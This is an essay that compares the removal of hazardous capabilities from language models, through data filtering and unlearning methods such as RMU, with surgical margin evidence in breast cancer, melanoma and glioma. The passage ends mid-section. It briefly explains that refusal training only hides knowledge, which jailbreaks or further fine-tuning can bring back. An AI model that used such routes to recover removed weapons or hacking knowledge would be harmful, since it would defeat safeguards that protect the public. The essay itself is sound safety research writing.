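# Surgical Margins and Brain Mapping as a Model for Removing Capabilities from AI

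## Removing capabilities from AI models and removing tumours

Capability removal is any change to an AI model's training data or weights that is meant to make the model unable to do a certain thing. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output.) Developers of large language models, which learn to answer questions and write programs by learning to predict text, mainly want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. Some commercial releases already use the practice. Tencent limited the cybersecurity data behind its open-source model Hy4 to "defensive" content, as Reuters reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Moonshot AI had taken a similar step with Kimi K3.1 Pro a few days earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot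 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Dangerous knowledge has no clear boundary. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sorted biology into three bands: general facts, such as what mitochondria do; expert virology, such as how to reconstruct a virus in the laboratory; and recipes for a weapon. They tried to remove the middle band, because the recipes depend on it, and to keep as much of the first as possible. But people who design vaccines and gene therapies also need the middle band. A developer who removes too little leaves a residual hazard, a dangerous capability that is still present or easy to recover. Removing too much causes collateral loss, the disappearance of useful ability.

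Cancer surgeons face the same problem when they remove tumours. Many tumours have no clear border and lie among tissue the patient needs, so a surgeon can remove too much or too little. Surgery has decades of trials, patient cohorts and measurement methods on how much to remove, while AI research has a few years of experiments, many of them on small models.

### How developers remove a capability

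The most direct method, data filtering, leaves unwanted material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered in two stages. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than nine in ten of the documents they then filtered contained fewer than two of those terms and went straight into the training data. A second, much smaller model scored the rest, and the filter discarded any that scored above a threshold. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, so that a harmless article lost only its offending phrases. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they tested whether filtering could remove medical knowledge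 while preserving knowledge of biology, a related field.

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge and removes it by further training or by editing the weights. The idea came from privacy law. European rules let people demand that their data be erased, but deleting a record from a database does little if a model has memorised it. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace the early work, which aimed for a model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without those records. Retraining a large model costs too much, so researchers look for approximations.

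Safety researchers use unlearning techniques inherited from privacy work, but a capability is harder to remove than the particular records named in a privacy request. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge in combination, some of them harmless on their own, and so it spreads more widely through a model's weights. They define success as the model no longer showing the knowledge or behaviour in a given body of examples, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. The examples the model should lose form the forget set, and those on which it should stay as good as before form the retain set. Between the two lies adjacent knowledge, which is harmless but close in content to the target, as general medicine is to virology.

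The oldest way to unlearn with these two sets is to run training backwards on one of them. Ordinary training lowers a loss, which for a language model is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Good prediction means low loss. Gradient ascent changes the weights in whatever direction raises the loss on the forget set. Used alone it wrecks a model quickly, so researchers combine it with ordinary training on the retain set and minimise

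$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ sets how much a rise in forget loss counts against a rise in retain loss. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, use a version of this formula that gives extra weight to the tokens the model predicts most confidently, so that the best-learned material goes first.

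A different family of methods works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The best known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which later studies use as a standard point of comparison. It picks one layer of the network. When the input comes from the forget set, training pushes that layer's activations towards a random direction, so that the later layers receive something close to noise. When the input comes from the retain set, training holds the activations to what the original model produced. In symbols,

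$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert M(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert M(x) - M_0(x) \rVert^2,$$

with $M$ the activations of the model under treatment, $M_0$ those of the untouched original, $u$ the random direction, $c$ the strength of the push and $\alpha$ the weight on preservation.

An early version, named CUT, took its direction from the difference between prompts that cast the model as a novice and as an expert. On a model with 7 billion weights, it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a broad academic exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but this small average drop obscured sharp losses in introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attribute these losses to their retain set, which was general encyclopaedia text and did not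 indicate which biology knowledge the method should leave intact.

The last approach prepares for removal during training. Developers reserve a small share of the weights in each layer for the hazardous topic. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which training on text labelled hazardous changes only the reserved weights. For some of the harmless text, developers set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

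### Settings of aggressiveness

All of these methods require someone to choose how strongly to remove the capability. With $\lambda$ near zero, the formula above describes ordinary training on the retain set, and the model forgets little. If $\lambda$ is large, training allows almost any loss of performance on the retain set in exchange for more forgetting. In RMU, by contrast, raising the preservation weight $\alpha$ weakens the removal, while raising $c$ strengthens it.

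The number of training steps matters just as much. As $p$ approaches zero, $-\log p$ grows without limit, while the retain loss can never fall below zero. An optimiser can therefore always improve its score by making the forget set less probable, and because the formula has no minimum, researchers must decide when to stop. Wybitul and colleagues stop once the forget loss exceeds, by a small buffer, that of a comparison model that never saw the forget set, because they regard any further rise as damage rather than forgetting. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the retain loss to limit damage, rejecting any run in which it rises more than 0.05 above its starting value.

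In data filtering, the threshold determines how much text is removed. Rathi and Radford varied theirs so that the filter removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters in the last phase of training. The strong filter discarded every document with two or more listed terms, 9.36% of the total. The weak filter used a second model to keep those that looked harmless, and discarded 4.96%. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of its targets at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. This harmless text is the counterpart to the healthy tissue a surgeon removes with a tumour. A better classifier removes less of it, but no classifier so far has avoided removing any, so choosing a threshold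 still means weighing the harmless text lost against the hazardous text left in.

### Removal is different from refusal

Most safeguards on released models do not remove dangerous knowledge. Refusal training, for example, rewards a model for declining dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in the weights. According to Sondej and colleagues, the usual forms of this training change the weights only slightly, enough to hide the knowledge, which can then come back through a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the training) or by accident when someone trains the model further on something else. A jailbreak cannot recover knowledge that the model lacks. Removing knowledge instead of hiding it matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer cannot monitor what they do.

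In practice, removing a capability is harder to distinguish from suppressing it than the definitions suggest. Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically masks a capability and leaves the underlying mechanism largely intact. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report by Sondej's group, places removal from the weights on a scale between suppressing behaviour and resisting every possible retraining attack. Filtering has generally held up better than unlearning because the model never had the knowledge, but it isn't guaranteed to last. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), found filtering effective and selective in models of proteins, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Researchers therefore have to test whether a method counts as removal,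 usually with a relearning test, in which they retrain the treated model and record how much of the capability returns and how much retraining that takes.

### What surgeons mean by margin, residue and recurrence

Resection means cutting out tissue. The margin is the healthy-looking tissue that the surgeon removes around a tumour in case it contains tumour cells too sparse to see. Residual disease is any tumour left after surgery, and recurrence is the tumour's return months or years later.

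The difficulty of removing a tumour depends a good deal on its edge. Some benign lumps grow inside a fibrous capsule, which a surgeon can follow to remove the lump with hardly any loss of healthy tissue. A hazardous capability has no such capsule. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* gives a small example. When the researchers trained a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. They guess that the training mostly damaged the model's handling of the English word "capital". Researchers use the term "entanglement" for this sharing of structure between what should be removed and what should be kept.

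The closer comparison is a glioma, a tumour that arises from the brain's supporting cells and infiltrates working tissue. Scans show the dense part but miss the scattered cells beyond it. In many other organs, a surgeon can remove a wide margin of tissue around a tumour because the patient can spare it. In the brain, the next centimetre may be needed for speech or hand movement. Chen, Bergsneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative functional brain mapping for glioma surgery*, give the standard of care as maximal safe resection, which means removing as much tumour as possible without lasting harm to function. They cite studies of some slower-growing gliomas that link resection beyond the visible edge with fewer recurrences and longer survival. They also cite work by Gerritsen and colleagues on glioblastoma, the most aggressive common type. Patients with a complete resection and no new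 deficit did best, with a median survival of 19 months. Those with a complete resection and a deficit lived no longer than those whose surgeons had left tumour behind and spared function. The patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, and some tumours are in places that make it easier both to remove them completely and to avoid a deficit, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of surgical restraint alone. Still, the figures offer little support for removing as much tumour as possible regardless of the harm to function.

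The brain areas that control speech and movement vary in position from person to person, and a growing glioma can push them aside or cause the brain to reorganise around it. An anatomy atlas is therefore not enough, so surgeons map each patient's brain during the operation. AI developers face a similar problem, but they don't have even a general atlas of where capabilities are located in a model.

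### Surgery as an image in AI research

Researchers on unlearning already describe their work in surgical terms. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), which removes abilities by pruning selected parts of a network, calls its approach "post-hoc model surgery", and *LLM Surgery* (2024) presents a method that deletes some knowledge and updates other knowledge at once. Most earlier methods damage the model and then try to repair it by retraining, but Sondej's group writes that "Unlearning should be like a precise surgery rather than a lobotomy." Their technique, disruption masking, computes for every weight the change that would promote forgetting and the change that would help the retain set, and allows the first only where both point in the same direction. Rathi and Radford doubt that capabilities can be removed this way. They write that models are not organised in a way that lends itself to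 "surgical" extraction after the fact, so they filter the data instead.

These works use surgery as little more than a metaphor for precision. No established theory connects unlearning with the clinical evidence on margins, mapping and survival, so the pairs in the table below are only analogies. They suggest what to measure and where to expect problems, but a result in one field proves nothing about the other. The analogy also doesn't fit data filtering, which happens before the model has learned the capability.

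| In surgery | In an AI model |
|---|---|
| Tumour | Hazardous capability |
| Infiltration: tumour cells scattered through working tissue | Entanglement: hazardous and useful knowledge share structure |
| Margin: healthy tissue removed around the tumour | Margin: harmless material removed along with the hazardous |
| Residual disease | Residual hazard |
| Recurrence | Return of the capability after further training |
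| Functional tissue beside the tumour | Adjacent knowledge |
| Mapping by electrical stimulation of the brain | Disturbing parts of the model and recording which abilities fail |
| Lasting neurological deficit | Collateral loss |
| Decision to stop cutting | Choice of $\lambda$, number of steps or filter threshold |

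## How wide a surgical margin needs to be

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer on the assumption that removing more tissue gave a better chance of a cure. The standard operation, the Halsted radical mastectomy, removed the whole breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. Later surgeons tried breast-conserving surgery, which removes only the tumour and a rim of tissue around it and is followed by radiotherapy. In randomised trials, overall survival was the same after breast conservation as after mastectomy, according to *Optimizing Surgical Margins in Breast Conservation*. Emmadi and Wiley (2012), in *Evaluation of Resection Margins in Breast Conservation Therapy*, trace the trend towards smaller operations combined with radiation to that result. In a recent large population study cited in *Margin status, re-excision, and completion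 mastectomy after oncoplastic versus conventional breast-conserving surgery*, removing both breasts greatly reduced cancers in the opposite breast but did not reduce deaths from breast cancer.

Survival could still depend on the width of the rim of healthy tissue removed with the tumor, even though it did not depend on removing the whole breast. A developer setting a filter threshold faces a similar question about how much to remove.

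### Positive, close and negative margins

After the operation, a pathologist coats the outside of the removed tissue with ink, slices it and looks under a microscope for the tumour cells nearest the ink. The distance from those cells to the ink is the margin width. If tumour cells touch the ink, the margin is called positive, and the surgeon has probably cut through tumour and left some behind. If there is a small gap, the margin is called close, and if the gap is larger, it is called negative, or clear. Any gap is wide enough under the American rule of "no ink on tumour".

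Surgeons have disagreed about how wide the margin should be. In a survey of nearly 1,000 breast surgeons described in *Optimizing Surgical Margins in Breast Conservation*, 15% accepted no ink on tumour, 21% wanted 1 mm, 50% wanted 2 mm and 12% wanted 5 mm. British guidelines class anything under 1 mm as positive, so a specimen can be positive in Britain but negative in the United States. *Clinicopathological Predictors of Positive Resection Margins in Breast-Conserving Surgery* therefore applies both countries' rules to the same patients. The choice of rule greatly affects how many patients have a positive margin. In a Manchester cohort described below, 20.6% had tumour within 1 mm of the ink, but only 6.2% had tumour on it.

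A positive margin also does not always mean that tumour remains in the patient. *Re-Excision After Positive Margins in Breast-Conserving Surgery* (D'Archi, Carnassale and colleagues, 2025) reports that surgeons found no remaining tumour in 51.1% of patients who had a second operation because of a positive margin.

### Breast cancer: one millimetre or none

Nehmat Houssami and colleagues supplied most of the evidence for the American rule. In 2010 they pooled 21 studies with 14,571 patients and found that a positive margin multiplied the odds of the cancer returning in the same breast by 2.42, as *Novel techniques for intraoperative assessment of margin involvement* reports. Two American professional societies based their 2014 consensus on a later analysis of 33 studies and 28,162 patients, according to *Impact of consensus guidelines for breast‐conserving surgery*. *Recurrence Rate Following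 Breast Conservation Surgery* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the updated odds ratios as 2.44 for positive margins and 1.74 for close ones. But once Houssami's group adjusted for length of follow-up, widening the margin from no ink on tumour to 1, 2 or 5 mm made no difference to local recurrence.

Those findings seem to conflict, because if close margins are worse than negative ones, some extra width ought to help. One likely reason is that each study set its own threshold for "close", so comparing the studies gives only a rough idea of the effect of a single millimetre.

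The consensus changed practice all the same. *Success rates of re-excision after positive margins for invasive lobular carcinoma* followed a group of patients with lobular cancer, which tends to spread through the breast in thin lines. Among those whose margins were already negative, the share who had another operation fell from 27.8% to 2.9% after 2014. The rule does not cover pure ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts, for which the American threshold is 2 mm, according to *Breast-Conserving Surgery in Multicentric Breast Cancer*. This disease often grows with gaps, so a clean edge may lie between two patches of it.

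James Bundred and colleagues challenged the consensus in 2022 with a meta-analysis of 68 studies and 112,140 patients (HealthDay, 2022). As well as local recurrence, they looked at distant recurrence, which is cancer in other parts of the body and is far more dangerous than a new lump in the same breast. In five studies published since 2010, patients with tumour on ink had 2.41 times the rate of distant recurrence of those with negative margins. When Bundred's group counted close margins together with positive ones, the ratio fell to 1.44. They concluded that surgeons should aim for at least 1 mm. Wang and colleagues were unpersuaded, because the effect of close margins (under 2 mm) in that analysis was weak and could be due to bias. They regard the 1 mm recommendation as a pragmatic choice.

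*Distant recurrence and margin involvement in invasive breast cancer* (Michael, Broggio and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, used more precise data from five breast units in Greater Manchester, where pathologists had recorded the exact margin width. Among 2,030 women who had breast-conserving surgery, those with margins under 1 mm had a rate of distant recurrence 1.73 times that of women with margins over 2 mm. The 95% confidence interval for this hazard ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.03 to 2.88. The hazard ratio for local recurrence was 2.16, with an interval of 1.31 to 3.58.

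Margins between 1 and 2 mm did not differ significantly from wider ones, but the confidence intervals were broad (0.72 to 2.95 for distant recurrence), so the second millimetre could still have a real benefit. Among the women who also had chemotherapy, margins of 1 to 2 mm were associated with a higher rate of distant recurrence.

The British and American rules differ on margins between zero and 1 mm. Michael and colleagues examined this range by excluding every patient with tumour on ink. In the whole cohort, including women who had mastectomies, the rate of local recurrence was still 1.56 times as high when the margin was under 1 mm. This is the best argument so far for the British rule, though it concerns only local recurrence.

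### Why the breast data cannot settle the matter

None of these studies assigned margin width at random, so their results may be confounded. A tumour that sends fine strands through the breast is harder to cut out cleanly, and it may also be more likely to spread, whatever the surgeon does. A positive margin would then partly be a marker of a more aggressive tumour.

In the Manchester data, for example, women who went to a doctor with symptoms had 1.39 times the odds of an involved margin and 1.77 times the rate of distant recurrence, compared with women whose cancer was found at screening. An analysis that ignored how the cancer was found would attribute some of the difference in recurrence to the margin.

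Adjusting for recorded differences between patients can greatly reduce the apparent effect of a narrow margin. Michael and colleagues also studied 16,420 women in the English cancer registry who had breast-conserving surgery. By the end of follow-up, breast cancer had killed 5.6% of those with margins under 1 mm and 3.4% of those with wider margins, a ratio of about 1.6. After adjustment for age, stage, grade and other factors, the hazard ratio was 1.28, so more than half of the apparent excess had disappeared. Nobody knows how much of the rest would disappear if registries recorded more about each tumour. The most aggressive grade of tumour had a hazard ratio of 8.91 in the same analysis, so even a modest error in measuring aggressiveness could produce a margin effect as large as the one that remained.

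Small cohorts have the opposite weakness, since they can miss an effect that exists. In 2014, surgeons in Cambridge decided to accept a single margin under 1 mm as long as no tumour touched the ink. Wang and colleagues followed 372 of their patients for a median of 5.2 years and found local recurrence in six (1.6%), with no significant link to margin width. But only 26 women had the close margins the policy allowed. One of them had a local recurrence (3.8%), compared with four of the 332 with wider margins (1.2%), and these are too few cases to show whether the policy is safe. The benefit is clearer, since those 26 women avoided another operation and reoperations fell by a third.

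Randomised trials have tested a related question, whether extra steps during breast-conserving surgery reduce positive margins. In some trials, surgeons shaved an extra layer from the walls of the cavity after removing the tumour; in another, they checked the specimen with a probe during the operation. *Impact of intraoperative margin optimization strategies compared to standard breast-conserving surgery* (Mirza, Moaz and colleagues, 2025) pooled these trials. The odds of a positive margin fell by 60%, and there were 169 fewer repeat operations per 1,000 patients. The trials followed patients for a median of only 12 months, too short to learn whether fewer positive margins meant fewer recurrences.

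### Melanoma: randomising the width itself

Surgeons have directly compared margin widths in trials on melanoma, a skin cancer. They first cut out the visible lesion for diagnosis and later remove a wider ring of skin around the scar. Everyone in the trials has therefore already had the visible tumour removed, so the trials compare only how much extra tissue surgeons remove. The margins are given in centimetres because surgeons measure them on the skin before cutting.

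The physician William Handley proposed the wide margin in 1907 after studying a single case. Margins of 5 cm then remained standard for over 50 years, according to *A Review of Contemporary Guidelines and Evidence for Wide Local Excision* (Orme and Moncrieff, 2024). Some margin does have a biological basis. The review cites a study of 19 melanomas of the palms, soles and nails, 16 of which had genetically abnormal cells in normal-looking skin. These cells extended an average of 4.5 mm beyond the edge of the invasive tumour, less than a tenth of the old 5 cm margin.

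An early trial by the World Health Organization's melanoma group compared 1 cm and 3 cm margins for thin melanomas and found no significant difference in survival. Orme and Moncrieff describe the later trials, and *Wide versus narrow excision margins for high-risk, primary cutaneous melanomas* (Hayes, Maynard and colleagues, 2016) reports the long-term results of the British one. In the table, thickness is the depth of the tumour in the skin, the main guide to how dangerous it is. A hazard ratio above 1 favours the wider margin.

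| Trial | Tumour thickness | Margins | Patients | Survival, narrow against wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | under 2.1 mm | 2 v 5 cm | 326 | 87% v 86% alive at 10 years |
| First Swedish | 0.8–2.0 mm | 2 v 5 cm | 989 | melanoma death: hazard ratio 1.22 (0.88–1.69) |
| Intergroup | 1–4 mm | 2 v 4 cm | 486 | 70% v 77% free of melanoma death at 10 years (p = 0.07) |
| Scandinavian | over 2 mm | 2 v 4 cm | 936 | melanoma death: hazard ratio 0.95 (0.78–1.16) |
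| British | over 2 mm | 1 v 3 cm | 900 | melanoma death: hazard ratio 1.24 (1.01–1.53) |

Only the British trial produced a significant difference. After a median of 8.8 years, melanoma had killed 194 of the 453 patients with 1 cm margins and 165 of the 447 with 3 cm margins. Deaths from all causes, 253 and 241, did not differ significantly. Surgical complications were more common with the wider margin, affecting 15% of patients against 8%. Hayes and colleagues concluded that 1 cm is too little for melanomas thicker than 2 mm, but their estimate of the benefit is imprecise. Ten-year survival from melanoma differed by about 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

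Orme and Moncrieff doubt that the margin caused the difference. None of the patients had a sentinel node biopsy, which examines the first lymph node to receive fluid from the tumour and can reveal undetected spread. If more patients in the narrow group already had such spread, that group would have had more deaths at any margin. *1 Versus 2-cm Excision Margins for pT2-pT4 Primary Cutaneous Melanoma (MelMarT)* (Moncrieff, Gyorki and colleagues, 2018) later reported this kind of imbalance in a trial that randomised 400 patients. Biopsies found cancer in the nodes of 15.2% of one group and 22.9% of the other.

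The objection is weaker than it first appears, because Hayes and colleagues' p-value of 0.041 already allows for unlucky allocation. If the margin made no difference, about one trial in 25 would show a gap at least this large by chance. Blaming hidden spread means assuming that this was such a trial. That is quite possible with half a dozen trials on the subject, but the other trials are open to the same risk.

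The Scandinavian trial followed patients for a median of 19.6 years, lost track of fewer than 1%, and found 2 cm margins as good as 4 cm ones. This is also compatible with the British result, since the benefit of extra width could end somewhere between 1 and 2 cm. Australian and European guidelines fall in that range, recommending 1 cm for the thinnest invasive melanomas and 2 cm for thick ones, according to *Cutaneous Melanoma Management*.

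The MelMarT trials make the remaining comparison, 1 cm against 2 cm. In the pilot by Moncrieff and colleagues, 34.9% of patients with 2 cm margins needed a skin graft or flap to close the wound, compared with 13.6% of those with 1 cm margins. Quality of life a year later was the same in both groups, so the harm from the wider cut lay mostly in the extra surgery. Showing that 1 cm is as safe requires a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the narrower margin is worse by more than a set amount. Because melanoma seldom returns at the site, the researchers estimated that such a trial would need nearly 10,000 patients.

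The main trial, MelMarT-II, is smaller. It closed to new patients in August 2025 with 3,008 enrolled and should finish in December 2029, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *1 cm vs 2 cm wide surgical excision margins* (2021). No results are out yet. In April 2025 the investigators changed the main outcome from recurrence near the original site to recurrence anywhere in the body or death from any cause. More patients will have one of these events, which helps a smaller trial reach a firm answer. But many of the events will be unrelated to the margin, and in a non-inferiority trial such events tend to make the two groups look alike. The separate figures for local recurrence will therefore deserve as much attention as the main result.

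The Dutch NORMA-2 trial, which began in November 2025 and plans to enrol 1,749 patients, tests leaving out the second excision when the first has removed the whole tumour, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Multicenter Phase 3 Randomized Controlled Trial of NO Re-excision MelanomA*.

### Glioma: how much of the visible tumour

A glioma surgeon often cannot get as far as a margin. The practical question is how much of the visible tumour to take, and surgeons express the answer as the extent of resection:

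$$\text{extent of resection} = \frac{V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $V$ is the tumour's volume on a scan. In most of the older studies this meant only the part that lights up when the patient receives a contrast dye. The percentage can mislead, because taking 98% of a 50 cm³ tumour leaves 1 cm³ behind, and so does taking 90% of a 10 cm³ tumour.

*Does Molecularly Guided Therapy Change the Surgical Goals of Glioma Resection?* (Ul Haq, Irshad and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two glioblastoma studies that dominate the discussion. In 2001, Lacroix and colleagues reported on 416 patients. Median survival was 13.0 months for those who had at least 98% of the tumour removed and 8.8 months for the rest. In 2011, Sanai and colleagues studied 500 patients and found that survival was longer when at least 78% of the tumour was removed, and kept improving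 up to 100%. This steady gain suggests that there is no sharp threshold, although surgeons sometimes quote 78% and 98% as rival thresholds. It also suggests that a surgeon who cannot reach 98% still has reason to remove as much as is safe.

All of this evidence comes from patients whose surgeons chose how aggressively to operate. Surgeons operate most aggressively on younger, fitter patients with conveniently located tumours, and those patients would live longer anyway. Ul Haq and colleagues call the survival benefit due to resection alone "uncertain", and know of no randomised trial that has directly tested the extent of resection.

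The closest evidence comes from a trial in which Stummer and colleagues randomised 322 patients to ordinary surgery or surgery with 5-ALA, a dye that makes tumour tissue glow under blue light. Surgeons removed all the contrast-enhancing tumour in 65% of patients with the dye and 36% without it. Six months later, 41% of patients in the dye group were alive without tumour growth, compared with 21% in the other group. The trial did not show longer overall survival, but it was too small to detect the likely benefit reliably. If complete removal adds about four months, the gap that Lacroix and colleagues saw, then achieving it in an extra 29% of patients would raise average survival across the whole group by little more than a month. The trial does give randomised support to the view that removing more visible tumour delays its regrowth.

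### Cutting beyond the visible glioma

Glioma cells often reach 10 to 20 mm past the tumour edge visible on a scan (Patel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, *Supramaximal resection in gliomas*). Some surgeons therefore also remove normal-looking or faintly abnormal brain around the tumour, a practice they call supramaximal or supramarginal resection. The term covers operations ranging from trimming a little beyond the bright, contrast-enhancing tumour to removing a whole lobe. An international group has proposed a common definition, under which the surgery leaves none of the contrast-enhancing tumour and no more than 5 cm³ of the fainter abnormality around it.

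*Efficacy Assessment of Supramarginal Resection Versus Gross Total Resection in Glioblastoma* (Chaulagain, Smolanka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the studies that compare supramarginal resection with removing only the visible tumour. The death rate was 10% lower after the larger operation (hazard ratio 0.90, interval 0.84 to 0.97), but results varied widely between studies. Their hazard ratios ran from 0.08, a 92% lower death rate, to 1.03, a 3% higher one. An estimated 96% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average does not describe any particular operation. Three of the six studies in the survival analysis supplied about 80% of the weight, and a single study of elderly patients accounts for more than four-fifths of all the patients in the review.

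The paper also contains a plain error. One of the five studies listed for its separate analysis of median survival is a 1996 article on surgery for non-cancerous lesions where the skull meets the spine, which has no bearing on glioblastoma. The figure of 0.90 does not depend on that article, but the error is a reason for caution about the rest of the paper.

Selection bias is probably an even bigger problem here than in the older studies. Surgeons can remove healthy-looking brain only where the patient can spare it, so most patients who have the larger operation have tumours in such areas. Several of the pooled studies looked at removing part of a lobe in these areas. Mapping the brain while the patient is awake lets surgeons attempt larger removals, but it does not make the groups comparable. Age may matter too. Ul Haq and colleagues cite work by Molinaro and colleagues in which removing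 the fainter surrounding tumour was associated with longer survival in younger patients with the most common form of glioblastoma, but not in those over 65.

The published results look better for slower-growing gliomas, but they come from very few patients. In a series by the French surgeon Hugues Duffau, none of the 15 patients whose resections went beyond the visible edge had a tumour become more malignant over about three years, compared with seven patients in a comparison group. This is encouraging, but one surgeon selected the patients.

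### How radiotherapy and drugs change the width needed

In studies of breast cancer and glioma, patients do worse when surgeons leave known tumour behind, though confounding may inflate the difference. How much it helps to remove more tissue than that depends on the disease. In invasive breast cancer, nobody has shown a consistent benefit from margins wider than about 1 mm. In thick melanoma, widening the margin from 1 to 2 cm may help. In glioblastoma, the benefit of cutting past the visible edge is unproven, even though tumour cells extend beyond it. Biology explains some of this variation, and so does the treatment after surgery, because stray cells matter less if that treatment will kill them.

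Radiotherapy is the clearest case. The "no ink on tumour" rule applies only to women who will have the whole breast irradiated. The randomised evidence on radiotherapy is much stronger than any on margin width. Mirza and colleagues included two radiotherapy trials in their pooled figure for local recurrence, which makes that figure nearly useless for judging margins. But when they left out the trial of radiation given during surgery, the remaining trials showed a 69% reduction in the odds of local recurrence, and almost all the patients in them came from a trial of lumpectomy with and without whole-breast radiation. No study of an extra millimetre of margin has shown a comparable reduction. Bundred and colleagues put local recurrence after breast surgery at about 20% before additional treatments such as radiotherapy became common and at 5% or less now. The lower this risk is, the fewer recurrences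 there are for a wider margin to prevent.

Better treatment has led some surgeons to question even the rule about positive margins. *Omitting re-excision for focally positive margins after breast-conserving surgery* found that survival was no worse when surgeons did not operate again on patients whose tumour touched the ink only in a small spot. But the margin still matters when patients receive drugs. Among 5,246 women in the English registry who had chemotherapy after breast-conserving surgery, Michael and colleagues found a 33% higher rate of death from breast cancer when the margin was under 1 mm. Doctors choose chemotherapy for more dangerous tumours, so leftover cells may matter most in these patients.

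*Management of Localized Melanoma in the Anti-PD-1 Era* points out that all six of the older randomised melanoma trials took place before effective drugs existed. During the British trial, patients whose melanoma had spread to distant organs typically lived between 8 and 18 months. If drugs now save some of those patients, removing an extra centimetre of skin would prevent fewer deaths than it did in the 1990s. MelMarT-II allows patients to have modern drugs, so its results will apply better to current practice than those of the older trials.

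The same reasoning applies to AI models. Monitoring gives a company a second defence for a model on its own servers, but not for one whose weights it has released. A filter threshold that is adequate for a hosted model may therefore be too lenient for an open-weight one.

Glioma surgeons have only begun to face this choice. The drug vorasidenib slows the growth of low-grade gliomas with a mutation in the IDH gene, but it does not remove them. Ul Haq and colleagues argue that tumour left behind in patients with these gliomas is no longer simply a surgical failure, but they still advise surgeons to remove as much as they safely can.

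## Where a hazardous capability ends in a model

Surgeons can measure a margin in millimetres, but a language model has no corresponding distance because hazardous and useful knowledge share many of the same weights. Researchers instead look for the boundary in the training data, the model's internal representations and its behaviour. These three measurements can disagree, so a claim that a method has a narrow margin means little unless the developer specifies which measurement was used.

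### Margins in data, representations and behaviour

The margin in data is the harmless text that a filter discards along with the hazardous text. Its size depends on how much text the filter must keep or discard as a unit. A filter that works on whole documents must discard a long harmless article to remove one bad paragraph, and if it keeps the article, the model may learn from the paragraph. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from a few French phrases in its English training documents. They compared document filters with token filters, which work on individual tokens, in models with 521 million weights. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

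Token filtering also removed more than document filtering did. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The margin in representations is the distance between hazardous and useful examples inside the model. Researchers can treat a model's activations for a passage, which are a long list of numbers, as a point in a space with many dimensions. Passages on one subject form a cloud of points, and the clouds for two subjects may lie far apart or overlap. This distance depends on the model as well as the subject. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a study of image generators, reports an entanglement coefficient for the concept "castle" of 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in its successor SDXL. A developer therefore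 can't measure a concept's boundary in one model and reuse the result for the next.

The margin in behaviour consists of the harmless questions that a model could answer before the removal and can't answer afterwards. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, describe it as a curve. For a removed topic $c$,

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\,U(\theta,c') - U(\theta',c')\,\big],$$

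where $U$ is the share of questions on a topic that the model answers correctly, $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the treated one, and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two topics. The curve gives the average loss of accuracy at distance $x$ from the target. With most of the eight unlearning methods they tested, the loss was largest near the target and faded gradually, so the behavioural margin has a definite width only once someone decides how much loss is too much.

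### Removing biology and keeping medicine

An experiment by Shilov and colleagues shows how these margins can differ. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to leave out biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They also tracked medicine, chemistry and the environment, adjacent subjects that the models should keep.

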